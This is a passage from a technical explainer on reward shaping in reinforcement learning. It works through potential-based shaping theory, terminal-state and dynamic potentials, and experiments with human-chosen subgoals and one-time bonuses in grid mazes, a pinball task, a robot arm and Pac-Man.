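The proof also suggests an ideal potential, the optimal value function V* of the original task. In the ten-square corridor, V* is 0.66 for square 5 and 0.59 for square 4. With V* as the potential, every step to the right has a shaped reward of exactly 0, and stepping left from square 5 has a shaped reward of −0.12. The agent no longer has to wait for credit to spread back from the goal, because a wrong move in any square immediately gets a negative reward. A designer who knew V* would not need learning, but a rough estimate may be enough. For a grid in which each step had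 a reward of −1 and a move went as intended 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues estimated V* as minus the number of squares to the goal divided by 0.8.

### What it means to say that the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse result. According to their abstract, a designer who changes the reward in any other way risks teaching the agent a worse policy, unless the designer can assume something more about the task. (They make an exception for multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, which doesn't change which policy is best.) For every shaping reward without the potential form, there is some task in which it misleads the agent, though not necessarily the task at hand.

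The argument is short if F depends only on the states before and after a step. Suppose that any state may lead straight to the end of the episode, and define Φ(s) as −F(s, end), with a potential of 0 for the end itself. If F does not have the potential form, there must be two states s and s′ for which

F(s, s′) + γF(s′, end) ≠ F(s, end)

So the shaping reward favors one of two routes from s, either straight to the end or to the end by way of s′, by some discounted amount Δ. Suppose a task offers only these two routes, and its discounted reward is Δ/2 higher for the route that the shaping reward disfavors. That route is better by the task reward but worse once the shaping reward is added, so the agent learns to take the wrong one.

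A plain bonus is therefore unsafe for a designer who knows nothing about the task, but designers usually know something. For example, a designer who knew about the side passage in the corridor could have used a one-time bonus of 0.4 with confidence. Bonuses that the agent can collect only once also remove the incentive to circle back for them, without taking the potential form. But as the side passage shows, they can still lead the agent to take a longer route.

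Bahrpeyma describes newer methods that use this freedom. One is generalized reward matching, by Forbes and colleagues. It accepts any bonus but deducts all of it before the episode ends, increasing the deduction to offset the discount. With a discount factor of 0.9, a bonus of 0.5 requires a deduction of 0.5 / 0.9⁵ = 0.85 five steps later. The method works only in tasks with episodes, and a deduction cannot depend on future rewards.

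A later method by the same group uses the agent's current value estimates to adjust each bonus, so that an action worse for the task stays worse after shaping. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it kept the benefit of exploration bonuses, while the earlier corrections did no better than exploration without shaping. Its guarantee is weaker in one respect because it assumes that training ends with a stable policy.

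### The last state of an episode

The sum γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) contains a trap. If the episode ends after T steps, the first term doesn't shrink away, and it depends on where the agent finished. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows how this can reverse the best policy. An agent chooses between two final states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Since the starting state has a potential of 0, the shaped rewards are

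first state: 1,000γ

second state: 100 + 10γ

The agent prefers the worthless state whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, which covers nearly every discount factor that anyone uses.

Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the final step, but this only moves the problem back one step. Suppose the potentials of 1,000 and 10 belong to the states just before the two endings. The route to the worthless ending then receives 1,000γ on its first step and nothing on its last, while the other receives 10γ and then 100γ. The first route therefore has the higher total for any γ above 0.

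The remedy that works is to give every final state a potential of 0. The last step from a state s then has a shaping reward of −Φ(s), which removes whatever the agent has gained by moving to higher potentials. If the potential rises all the way to the goal, the agent gets a deduction as it arrives. In the corridor with V* as the potential, this deduction is 1 and exactly cancels the reward for the goal, but the agent still learns to go there because every other choice is worse.

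When an episode stops at a time limit, Grześ's rule also sets the potential of the agent's final state to 0. That state keeps its usual potential whenever the agent passes through it without the episode ending. Setting the potential to 0 causes a sudden deduction wherever the agent is when time runs out, which makes its rewards noisier unless the state includes the time left.

The harm from ignoring the rule depends on the step limit. In a navigation task with γ = 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps, *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) bounds the leftover term at γ³²⁴ times the largest potential, or about 4% of that potential. With a limit of 20 steps, the leftover term could reach 82%.

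### Potentials that change during learning

Designers learn more about a task while the agent is training, and some methods use the agent's own improving estimates as the potential. The original theorem does not cover this. As Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, pointed out, the earlier proofs assume that the potential of a state stays the same. They extended the result to potentials that change, provided that the designer uses the right version for each term:

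F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

Φₜ is the version of the potential in use when the agent leaves s, and Φₜ₊₁ is the version in use when it arrives in s′. The sum still telescopes, because each arrival uses the same version as the departure that follows it.

Suppose a charging station's potential varies between 1 and 3. If the agent arrives when the potential is 3, it earns 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. When it leaves, it loses 3, which the discount reduces to 2.7, even if the designer has since lowered the potential to 1. If the designer subtracted only 1, which the discount reduces to 0.9, the visit would earn a net 1.8, and an agent that could predict the changes could exploit a new loop by timing its visits.

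Bahrpeyma's restatement of the theorem adds two conditions. The potentials must stay within fixed limits, and in episodic tasks the final potential must not depend on the agent's actions. Setting the final potential to 0 satisfies the second condition.

A changing potential can cause problems with *replay*, a common technique in which the agent stores past steps and learns from them again later. If the program updates the potential of s′ in a stored step but keeps the old potential of s, the terms no longer cancel and the guarantee is lost. If it recalculates both terms with the current potential, each update is a valid case of fixed-potential shaping. But the agent then learns a slightly different problem each time the potential changes, and Bahrpeyma finds little existing theory on whether such learning converges.

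If the potential depends on the agent's own value estimates, the proof applies to a larger problem whose states include those estimates. According to Bahrpeyma, it doesn't follow that the best policy for the original task is unchanged. A designer who changes the potential on a fixed schedule has better reason to expect that policy to stay the same.

When several agents learn at once, the guarantee is that potential-based shaping neither adds nor removes Nash equilibria, which are combinations of policies where no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. But a task can have several equilibria, so shaping can still change how well the agents finally perform together, and Devlin and Kudenko note that it can improve their performance.

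### Shaping as a choice of starting values

Sutton and Barto advised putting hints into the agent's initial value estimates instead of its rewards. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for Q-learning with a table of values, potential-based shaping has the same effect as putting the hints in the initial estimates.

Wiewiora compares two agents. One starts with all estimates at 0 and receives the shaping reward. The other receives only the task reward, but each of its estimates Q(s, a) starts at Φ(s). Suppose square 4 of the corridor has a potential of 0.5 and square 5 a potential of 0.6, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. Both agents step from 4 to 5 for the first time.

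| | Agent with shaping rewards | Agent with initial values |
|---|---|---|
| Old estimate for "right" in square 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Reward received | 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.04 | 0 |
| Discounted best estimate in square 5 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 |
| Difference between new and old estimate | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Corrected estimate | 0.004 | 0.504 |

Both agents make the same correction, so their estimates still differ by the potential of the square. Since every step preserves this difference, it remains however long the agents learn from the same experience.

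They also behave the same way, as long as they choose actions by comparing estimates within a state. Adding 0.5 to every estimate in square 4 doesn't change which is highest. This condition holds for the usual rule of taking the best action and occasionally a random one, and for the soft-max rule, which makes actions with higher estimates more probable.

The result explains why a bad potential cannot change the best policy. A table-based Q-learner that keeps trying every action and shrinks its step sizes suitably reaches the correct values from any starting point. For such an agent, Wiewiora recommends setting the initial values instead of altering the rewards, because it is easier. Shaping remains useful when there are too many states to list or when they vary continuously, as a bicycle's angle and speed do. The equivalence also holds only if the potential stays fixed, because initial values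 are set only once.

The result also shows that the level of the potential affects learning speed. Research on initial values had found that an agent whose estimates start below the true values may take a time exponential in the number of states and actions to first reach the goal. If the estimates start too high and actions have predictable results, the time grows only polynomially. An agent with high initial values gets less than it expected from whatever it tries, so it lowers its estimate for that action and tries another. With low initial values, it can spend a long time repeating the first action that turns out slightly better than expected. A designer unsure how promising a state is should therefore lean towards a potential that is too high.

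### Why a harmless potential can still slow learning

The theorem guarantees that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, but an agent may still take a long time to find that policy. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) gives no upper bound on this delay, since a bad potential can steer exploration away from the useful parts of the task.

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* shows by calculation that even a sensible potential can do this. An agent has to cross a grid that contains lava, and stepping into the lava ends the episode. The potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, divided by the distance at the start, so it rises from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. Halfway there, the potential is −0.5, and the best step towards the goal earns a shaping reward of 0.12. A step into the lava from there earns 0.5, because a final state must have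 a potential of 0.

Over a whole episode, dying and arriving both earn a shaping return of 1, so they differ only in task reward. But a new agent has no estimate of the rewards further along the path, so it compares only the immediate rewards, which are 0.5 for the lava and 0.12 for the best alternative. In Wiewiora's terms, every state in which the agent is alive starts with a negative value, while death starts with 0.

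Adding 1 to the potential of every non-final state removes the lava's attraction. Stepping into the lava then earns −0.5, while the best step forward still earns 0.11. In an unending task, adding a constant to the potential would shift all returns equally and couldn't affect the best policy. Bahrpeyma reports that Müller and Kudenko's 2025 experiments nevertheless found that such a shift measurably improved learning with neural networks. The shift also has a drawback here. It deducts up to 0.88 from the last step into the goal, and the task reward has to exceed that deduction before arriving looks good at first.

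Lo, Roice and colleagues (2024), in *Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models*, tested several potentials in a simulated game where an agent steers a ball around obstacles. The agent reached the goal fastest with their own method, which estimates the values of a few given subgoals by planning among them and uses the results to set the potential of nearby states. A potential based on straight-line distance to the goal had no significant effect until they multiplied it by 100, after which it also sped up learning. A potential that assigned each state a random number between −100 and 0 made learning worse than it was without shaping.

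Lo and colleagues' own potential at first led to a poor final policy when they replaced the simpler learner with a deep neural network. Some shaping rewards were ten times as large as the task's rewards, and the network did not learn well from them. They tried multiplying the shaping reward by 0.1 and, separately, clipping it to between −1 and 1. Either change made learning much faster than it was without shaping. Multiplying is safer in theory because a tenth of a potential is still a potential, whereas clipping breaks the telescoping sum, so the theorem no longer applies.

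Another of their experiments is relevant to designers with partial knowledge. Two routes led through a set of rooms to a goal, and one was slightly longer. When the only subgoals along the way were on the longer route, the agent settled on that route permanently. The shorter route was still the best policy under the shaped reward, as the theorem requires, but the potential drew the agent to the longer one early on, and it didn't explore enough to learn that the shorter one was better. For a designer with a limited training budget, the outcome is much the same as with the corridor agent that walked past the side passage. More exploration could fix the problem here, though, whereas the corridor agent would have kept preferring the long way however much it explored.

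Potential-based shaping also does little for agents that learn from complete returns instead of correcting their estimates after each step. Lo and colleagues name two such methods, REINFORCE and proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjust the policy directly according to the sum of discounted rewards. The potentials of intermediate states cancel in that sum. Suppose such an agent has never reached the goal, the task reward has always been 0, and every episode ends with a potential of 0. Its return is then −Φ(s₀) in every episode, whether it came within one step of the goal or never left the start, so it can't learn which was better. In practice, PPO often uses a learned value function to estimate the later part of the sum, which may preserve some of the benefit of shaping.

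## Subgoals named by ordinary people: four rooms, a pinball maze and a robot arm

A potential function assigns a number to every state, but someone who knows a task can usually provide much less, such as a short list of places to pass through in order. There are several ways to turn such a list into a potential, and some help the agent far more than others.

### Counting flags

Ng, Harada and Russell tried one way in their 1999 paper. Their agent crosses a grid in which it must pick up four numbered flags in order and then go to the goal. It loses 1 for every step, and there is no discounting. As Klassen sets out the experiment, the rough version of the potential was

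Φ₀(s) = −((5 − n − 0.5) / 5) × t

Here n is the number of flags collected so far, and t is an estimate of the number of steps needed to reach the goal. The four flags and the goal divide the trip into five stretches. After n flags, 5 − n stretches remain, and the 0.5 allows for the agent being, on average, halfway through the current one.

Suppose t is 40. The potential then starts at −36 and rises by 8 with each flag, reaching −4 after the fourth. The agent earns a shaping reward of 8 for each flag, 4 for arriving at the goal, where the potential is 0, and nothing for any other step. This estimate is crude because it treats the flags as evenly spaced and doesn't indicate which way to walk between them. Still, the agent learned faster with it than without shaping, and faster still with a more finely tuned estimate.

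Ng and colleagues knew every flag and its place in the order because collecting the flags was the task. They also expanded the agent's state to record which flags it had collected. In most tasks, the subgoals are only someone's opinion about a good route, and the state doesn't record which ones the agent has reached.

### Asking people for subgoals

Takato Okudo and Seiji Yamada wanted to know whether people without special training could supply useful subgoals. They published two methods in 2021. One, from the paper that distinguishes totally ordered from partially ordered subgoals, uses a fixed potential. The other learns the potential during training.

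For the learned version in *Reward Shaping with Dynamic Trajectory Aggregation*, Okudo and Yamada (2021) recruited ten people aged 23 to 60, half of them graduate students in computer science. None had expertise in choosing subgoals for these tasks. Each read an explanation, then marked two subgoals on each of two maps on a web page. The first map was a grid of four rooms joined by four hallways, where the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The second was a pinball maze, where the agent pushes a ball around obstacles and gets a reward of 10,000 when the ball reaches the target.

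About half of the participants put a subgoal in a hallway of the four rooms. In the pinball maze, their subgoals clustered in four regions where the route branches. The researchers set the number of subgoals at two because the best route through the four rooms passes through two hallways, so some of the knowledge in the participants' subgoals came from the designers.

In the third task, a simulated robot arm had to grasp a box and carry it to a target. Marking states on a map made little sense here, so five people with no background in computer science watched a film of the arm failing and described in writing how to do the task properly. In an earlier trial, some people had not known how to teach a robot, so these five were asked to explain the task as they would to their own child. All five gave the same two subgoals, moving the arm to where it could grasp the box and then grasping it.

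### Keeping the potential after a subgoal

In the fixed version, the potential depends on how far down the list the agent has got:

Φ = η × (number of subgoals reached so far)

The designer chooses η. Okudo and Yamada compared this with a naive version, in which the potential is η at a subgoal and 0 everywhere else. The two versions reward the first arrival equally but treat what follows very differently. With η = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the shaping rewards are:

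| Step | Counting version | Naive version |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the first subgoal | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Waiting there for a step | −0.0001 | −0.0001 |
| Leaving it | −0.0001 | −0.01 |
| Each later step before the second subgoal | −0.0001 | 0 |
| Going back to the first subgoal | −0.0001 | 0.0099 |
| Reaching the second subgoal | 0.0098 | 0.0099 |
| Leaving the second subgoal | −0.0002 | −0.01 |
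| Arriving at the goal, with its potential set to 0 | −0.02 | 0 |

The agent keeps nearly all of its bonus until the end of the episode under the counting version, whereas under the naive version it loses the bonus on the next step whichever way it moves, as in the corridor when only square 5 had a potential.

The agent can earn the bonus again by going back to the subgoal. This doesn't increase its return, but while the agent is still learning, its value estimates don't reflect that. In Wiewiora's terms, the naive version is the same as giving the subgoal a high starting estimate and every other square a starting estimate of 0. The subgoal then falsely appears more valuable than the squares around it, which attracts the agent as strongly from the goal side as from the start side.

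The peak also shrinks slowly. The step size α in the four rooms was 0.01, so each time the agent leaves the subgoal in some direction and finds nothing there, its estimate for that direction falls by only 1%. Halving an estimate takes 69 such attempts, and each of the four directions has its own estimate. Meanwhile, the peak's value spreads to the surrounding squares.

The counting version creates no peak. Its starting estimates are 0 before the first subgoal, η after the first and 2η after the second. The count never falls, so the agent can't return to a lower starting estimate.

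### Learning the potential from the list

The second method removes the need to choose η. Two subgoals divide an episode into three stretches, and the program keeps a single value V for each stretch, which serves as the potential of every state the agent visits during it. When a stretch z ends and the next one, z′, begins, the program corrects the value:

V(z) ← V(z) + α [r + γᵏ V(z′) − V(z)]

k is the number of steps that the stretch took, and r is the discounted task reward that the agent collected during it. For the goal's reward to enter the calculation at all, the program must also treat reaching the goal as the end of the last stretch.

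This builds on Grzes and Kudenko's *Learning Potential for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning with Tile Coding*, in which the agent learns a coarse value function alongside a detailed one and uses the coarse one as the potential. Credit spreads faster through a few large regions than through many small states. Grzes and Kudenko's method requires the designer to specify the regions, whereas Okudo and Yamada's program forms them from the agent's path, so the designer needs only the list of subgoals and a test for whether the agent has reached each one.

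Suppose the agent takes six steps over each stretch, with α = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and a goal worth 1. After its first success, the last stretch has a value of 0.0095, and the other two are still at 0. In the next episode, the agent earns about 0.0094 for reaching the second subgoal. It earns nothing for reaching the first until it has succeeded twice. If it keeps taking this route, the three values eventually settle at 0.843, 0.895 and 0.951. The agent then earns 0.043 for reaching the first subgoal and 0.046 for reaching the second, and it loses about 0.01 on each step before the goal that doesn't reach a subgoal.

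The final bonuses are more than four times as large as those from η = 0.01, and nobody had to guess them. But a learned potential that starts at 0 gives no guidance until the agent has found the goal at least once, and a sparse reward causes the most trouble before then. A fixed potential helps from the first subgoal onward. Okudo and Yamada found that their learned version helped in the middle of training but not at the start. They suggested starting with values above 0 but didn't know how to choose them, which brings back the problem of choosing η.

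*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) uses the agent's own current value estimate as the potential. This also removes the need for a list of subgoals, but the agent loses any knowledge that people could have supplied through that list.

### What the three experiments found

Okudo and Yamada compared agents that used human subgoals with agents that used random subgoals, no shaping, or the naive potential with human subgoals. They counted the episodes an agent needed before it could reach the goal within 50 steps in the four rooms and within 500 steps in the pinball maze. For the robot arm, the table shows the share of attempts that succeeded at the end of training.

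| Subgoals | Four rooms, fixed potential: episodes | Four rooms, fixed potential: final steps | Four rooms, learned potential: episodes | Pinball, learned potential: episodes | Robot arm, learned potential: final success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 35.9 | 19.1 | 33.0 | 115 | 0.67 |
| Random | 37.7 | 19.1 | 36.3 | 147 | 0.43 |
| None | 53.9 | 24.9 | 51.8 | 163 | 0.63 |
| Human, naive potential | 376 | 552 | 59.6 | 157 | 0.49 |

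In the four rooms, two subgoals from an untrained person reduced training by about a third, whichever method turned them into a potential. Agents with the fixed potential also ended up taking shorter routes than agents without shaping, 19.1 steps against 24.9. A potential leaves the best policy unchanged, so the agents without shaping had probably not finished learning. In the experiment with the learned potential, the final route lengths did not differ significantly.

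The naive potential did badly in both experiments. It took 376 episodes to reach the threshold in one and 59.6 in the other, where every move went as intended and η was 1. Even in the milder case, its results varied about three times as much from run to run as those without shaping, as one would expect if the false peak trapped some runs for a long time while others escaped early. The average of 552 final steps could have the same cause. If episodes stopped after 1,000 steps, as they did with the learned potential, roughly half of the agents may have been reaching the goal quickly while the rest were not reaching it at all.

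The comparison may also have been unfair to the naive potential. Okudo and Yamada tried η values of 1, 10 and 100 for it in the four rooms and chose 1, the same as the reward for the goal. A smaller value would have lowered the peak and might have done less harm, though it probably wouldn't have helped much, since the agent would still get no lasting credit for passing a subgoal.

### Why random subgoals worked in one task and failed in another

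In the four rooms, subgoals named by people were barely better than random ones. Okudo and Yamada attribute this to the large number of squares that lie on a best route. Of the 20 squares in the ten random pairs of subgoals, 13 were on one.

An agent crossing an empty five-by-five room from one corner to the opposite one needs at least eight steps and can choose among 70 equally short paths. Every one of the 25 squares is on at least one of these paths. A random subgoal in such a room therefore doesn't lengthen the journey, and it breaks it up almost as well as a sensible one.

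In the pinball maze, only about 20% of the random states were on a best route, and random subgoals did little better than no shaping. *Online Learning of Shaping Reward with Subgoal Knowledge* (Okudo and Yamada, 2021), the short version of the study, reports that agents with random subgoals or the naive potential performed almost the same as the unshaped agent. Human subgoals cut the time to reach the 500-step threshold by nearly 30%.

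The arm is harder still, because its state consists of 25 numbers, including the positions of the gripper and the box. A random subgoal might require the gripper to be in one corner and the box in another, and the agent has to match it to within 0.01, which it may never do. Since the subgoals are in a fixed order, an unreachable first subgoal also prevents the second from counting. People avoided this problem by naming something that every solution must include, since the arm has to grasp the box before it can carry it.

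However, an unreachable subgoal should leave the arm performing about as well as it did without shaping, whereas random subgoals made it perform considerably worse (0.43 against 0.63). Some random subgoals may have drawn the arm into useless positions. Chance may also have played a part, because each result is an average of only five runs.

The evidence that human subgoals beat random ones in the four rooms is weaker than the number of runs suggests. With the learned potential, the difference between them was significant at the thresholds of 300 and 50 steps, but not at 500 or 100. Each average covers 1,000 runs, and the significance test appears to have counted every run as a separate observation. But those runs used only ten people's choices and ten random pairs, so one unlucky random pair would have affected 100 runs. To show that people in general choose better subgoals than random ones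 in the four rooms, Okudo and Yamada would need more people and more random pairs, with fewer runs of each.

For the pinball maze, the paper is inconsistent about whether human subgoals were significantly better than random ones at the 3,000-step threshold. The text and one column of the table report a significant difference, but another column marks it as not significant. That column probably contains a misprint, with "random" in place of "naive", because the text reports a significant advantage over the naive potential only at 2,000 steps and below. At those lower thresholds, the text and the table both show that human subgoals were significantly better than random ones. The agents with human subgoals also performed significantly better than those with random ones at the end of the 200 episodes, but neither group had levelled off by then, so this is a difference in learning speed rather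 than in final performance.

The paper reports no significance test for the robot arm. The arm's final success rate was only slightly higher with human subgoals than with no shaping (0.67 against 0.63), but with the subgoals it reached 0.6 about 30 training rounds sooner.

More detailed knowledge worked even better where people could provide it. In the four rooms and the pinball maze, the agent learned faster when Okudo and Yamada assigned every state to a region than when it used the list of two subgoals. With the arm, the agent did better with the list, because nobody could say how to sensibly divide a space of 25 numbers into regions.

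### How large the bonus may be

A designer who uses the fixed potential has to choose η without knowing the values of the states. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, give conditions that narrow the choice. They look at the first time an agent tries an action. If all its estimates start at Q₀, its estimate for that action will rise only if

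R + F > (1 − γ) × Q₀

A helpful shaping reward should make this true for steps that reach a new subgoal and false for steps that make no progress. With γ = 0.99 and estimates that start at 0, η = 0.01 meets both conditions, since the shaping reward is 0.0099 for the first kind of step and −0.0001 for the second. But if the estimates start at 1, the right-hand side is 0.01 and the bonus of 0.0099 is slightly too small, so the agent would lower its estimate for reaching the subgoal, as it does for any other step.

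Müller and Kudenko found that such mismatches matter even with a perfect potential. They used the true optimal values as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid. An agent whose estimates started at 0 learned quickly, but agents whose estimates started at −1 or 1 had still not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps.

The goal's reward limits how large η can be. If the goal's potential is 0, the last step after two subgoals has a shaping reward of −2η, so arriving looks good at first only if 1 − 2η is above 0, which requires an η below 0.5. With an η of 1, the agent's first arrival would look like a loss of 1, although the estimate would recover with enough further visits. So for the four rooms, with estimates starting at 0, any η between 0 and 0.5 meets the conditions. This range is wide, but finding it requires knowing what the goal is worth. In the pinball maze, where the goal is worth 10,000,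 the upper limit would be 5,000.

When every step carries a penalty, no value of η works. The arm loses 1 for every step and gets 0 for success. For a subgoal to look good at first, η would have to be above about 1, but then arriving at the goal would look bad, because 0 − 2η is negative for any positive η. Okudo and Yamada (2023), in *Learning Potential in Subgoal-based Reward Shaping*, report that even their learned potential cannot make learning efficient under step penalties. That casts some doubt on the small advantage the learned potential showed with the arm two years earlier, under the same kind of reward. In tasks that mix positive and negative rewards, they did find that learning the potential worked better than fixing it.

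Müller and Kudenko cancel the step cost by shifting every non-final potential by a constant, as in the lava grid. With γ = 0.95, a cost of 1 per step and estimates starting at 0, the constant is −20. The shift worked well in some runs on a grid, but it also gave a shaping reward of about 20 for ending an episode anywhere, even by running out of time. In other runs, the agent got stuck returning to squares where an earlier episode had timed out.

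Long lists cause a separate problem that no choice of η can solve. In the counting version, reaching one more subgoal after n others earns

γ(n + 1)η − nη = η(γ − n(1 − γ))

At each step, discounting subtracts a small fraction of the agent's potential from its reward, so the loss grows with the potential. If every subgoal adds the same amount of potential, the hundredth brings no reward with γ = 0.99, and the tenth brings none with γ = 0.9. Every subgoal after that brings a negative reward. Müller and Kudenko avoid this by making the potential grow exponentially. If each subgoal doubles it, then with γ = 0.9 reaching the next one always earns 0.8 times the current potential. But the first of ten subgoals then has only 1/512 of the potential of the last, so the early bonuses become tiny if the potential must stay below the value of the goal.

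### Whether the agent knows what it has already reached

An agent's position doesn't determine how many subgoals it has reached. Bahrpeyma treats a potential that depends on the current step of a plan as an ordinary fixed potential over a larger state that includes the step. The guarantee that the best policy stays the same then applies to an agent that can see this larger state.

In Okudo and Yamada's four rooms, the state identified only the agent's square. The counting version gives the agent 0.0099 the first time it walks into a hallway, but −0.0001 if it steps out and makes the same move from the same square again. The agent's table has one entry for both cases, so it ends up with an average of the two.

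Even if the agent can't see the count, the shaping rewards still cancel over a whole episode as long as the potential ends at 0. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) extends the method to potentials that depend on everything the agent has done so far. But the estimates during the episode become less accurate, which weakens the usual argument that the agent will find the best policy. In the four rooms the problem should fade as the agent learns, because an agent on a short route rarely enters the same square twice. In the flag grid it would prevent the agent from learning the best policy, since the right direction from a given square depends on which flags the agent is still missing.

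The potential also has to return to 0 at the goal, and the published procedure for the learned version has no step that does this. It applies the usual formula on the last step as on any other. If the counting version made the same omission, the agent would keep part of its bonus for good, and it might take a longer route to collect it. Suppose the shortest route misses both subgoals and another route, k steps longer, includes them. The longer route has the higher return if

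γᵏ × (1 + 2γη) > 1

| η, with γ = 0.99 and a goal worth 1 | Longest detour that pays |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 step |
| 0.1 | 17 steps |
| 1 | 108 steps |

On a grid, a detour adds at least two steps, so with η = 0.01 the omission would do no harm. With η = 0.1, an agent with an 18-step route to the goal could nearly double its length to pass through a hallway that someone had wrongly marked as a subgoal.

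Some designers accept this risk deliberately. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) leaves the potential in place when an episode ends, giving up the guarantee for a stronger effect on learning speed. This is reasonable if the subgoals are almost certainly on a good route, as grasping the box is for the arm. It is less reasonable for the four rooms, where many participants seem to have assumed that the route through the lower right was the shortest.

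## Pac-Man and locked-door mazes: bonuses that can be collected only once

Bonuses from a potential cancel out by the end of the episode. Many designers use a simpler scheme in which the agent receives each bonus once and keeps it. Zhai and colleagues studied this practice in a paper posted in 2021 and published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* a year later. In their mazes, one-time bonuses made learning several times faster, but in one maze they also led every agent to settle on a route twice as long as necessary.

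### Subgoals that the agent cannot enter twice

A *one-way subgoal* is a state that the agent can enter at most once in an episode. In Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze, eating all the food pellets and avoiding ghosts. Eating a particular pellet is one-way because the agent cannot return to a state in which that pellet is uneaten. Picking up a key is also one-way if the agent cannot drop it. Reaching a square in an ordinary maze is not one-way, because the agent can leave the square and come back.

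A designer can turn a square into a one-way subgoal by putting a marker on it that disappears on the first visit. This rules out reward loops, but the state must then also record which markers are left. If the agent can collect ten markers in any order, each position in the maze corresponds to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states.

Zhai and colleagues distinguish two settings. In the *single-path* setting, every route to the goal passes through all the subgoals in the same order, as in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must get the key before opening the door. In the *multi-path* setting, different routes may pass through different subgoals, as in the team game Dota 2, where three towers block each road to the enemy's base and the team can choose which road to clear. The board game Go fits neither setting because its subgoals are unclear.

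### Four rewards for Pac-Man

In the Pac-Man experiment, one ghost always took the shortest path towards the player. The reward was 10 for winning and −10 for being caught. Zhai and colleagues trained Q-learning agents with four different reward functions and then had them play without random moves. Each figure below is the share of 1,000 test games that the agents won, from ten training runs.

| Reward per pellet | Reward per step survived | 500 episodes | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
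|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 89.5% | 93.7% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 0 | 33.0% | 78.0% | 92.6% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 0 | 57.8% | 93.6% | 95.7% | 97.0% | 97.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.9% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 7.7% | 12.9% |

Without a food bonus, the Pac-Man agent gets no positive reward until it clears the whole maze, and until then it learns only what to avoid. Its win rate then jumps from 0.6% to 89.5% within 500 episodes. We would expect such a jump if credit spreads backward from the last pellet, because an agent that plays only the second half of the game well still loses.

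With a food bonus, the agent learns something useful from every pellet it eats, even in games it loses. The bonus of 10 probably works faster than the bonus of 1 because a pellet worth 1 offsets only a tenth of the penalty for being caught. With the smaller bonus, a few early deaths can therefore keep the agent away from a part of the maze that still has food.

By 2,500 episodes, the food bonus makes little difference. The agent must eat every pellet to win, so it can't gain by leaving one uneaten. The remaining gap of at most 2.4 percentage points is too small to rank the three rewards with only ten training runs each.

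### Why rewarding survival backfired

The reward for surviving looks harmless, since a dead Pac-Man can't eat. But the agent can earn it at every step, and winning ends the game. With γ = 0.9, surviving forever would earn

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10

which is as much as the reward for winning. Suppose Pac-Man can eat the last pellet on the nth step from now and so earn 1 for the pellet and 10 for the win. Without the survival reward, finishing is worth 11 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ more than never finishing. With it, finishing also gives up all the later survival rewards, and the advantage shrinks to 2 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹. If γ is above about 0.917, there is no advantage left, and an agent that could dodge the ghost forever would do best by never finishing.

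Zhai and colleagues report that their agent concentrated on dodging the ghost, neglected the food and eventually got caught. Its win rate was still rising when training stopped, so the experiment does not show whether the survival reward changed which policy was best or only made the best policy much harder to learn.

A survival reward is useful in some other tasks. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) describes a simulated two-legged walker that earned a bonus of 0, 1 or 5 for each step on which it had not fallen. Test scores excluded the bonus, and walkers trained with a bonus of 1 did much better than the others. Those trained without a bonus had too much trouble discovering a basic gait, while those trained with a bonus of 5 collected it and neglected the rest of their reward. Staying upright is always part of walking, whereas dodging the ghost is useful only because it lets Pac-Man eat the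 remaining food.

Whether an agent's reward at each step is positive or negative can matter more than the information the reward carries. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) studies agents whose reward comes from a program that judges how closely they imitate demonstrations. Agents that received a positive reward at every step left their tasks unfinished, and agents that received a negative one tended to end the episode early. In some simple tasks, agents learned to reach the goal from negative rewards that contained no information about the demonstrations, because reaching it stopped the loss of reward.

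### From eight sweeps to three

Zhai and colleagues measured how much one-way subgoals help by counting sweeps of value iteration. In their example, a four-by-four grid with walls, the shortest route from the start to the goal takes eight steps. The agent reaches subgoals on the third and fifth steps, so the route is divided into stretches of three, two and three steps.

The table follows the values along the route for a goal worth 10, bonuses of 1 and γ = 0.9.

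| Square | Steps to the next reward | Sweep 1 | Sweep 2 | Sweep 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| After step 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| After step 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.81 |
| First subgoal | 2 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| After step 4 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Second subgoal | 3 | 0 | 0 | 8.10 |
| After step 6 | 2 | 0 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| After step 7 | 1 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

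After three sweeps, every square on the route has a positive value, and an agent that always takes the most promising step reaches the goal. Without the bonuses, the goal's value takes eight sweeps to reach the start.

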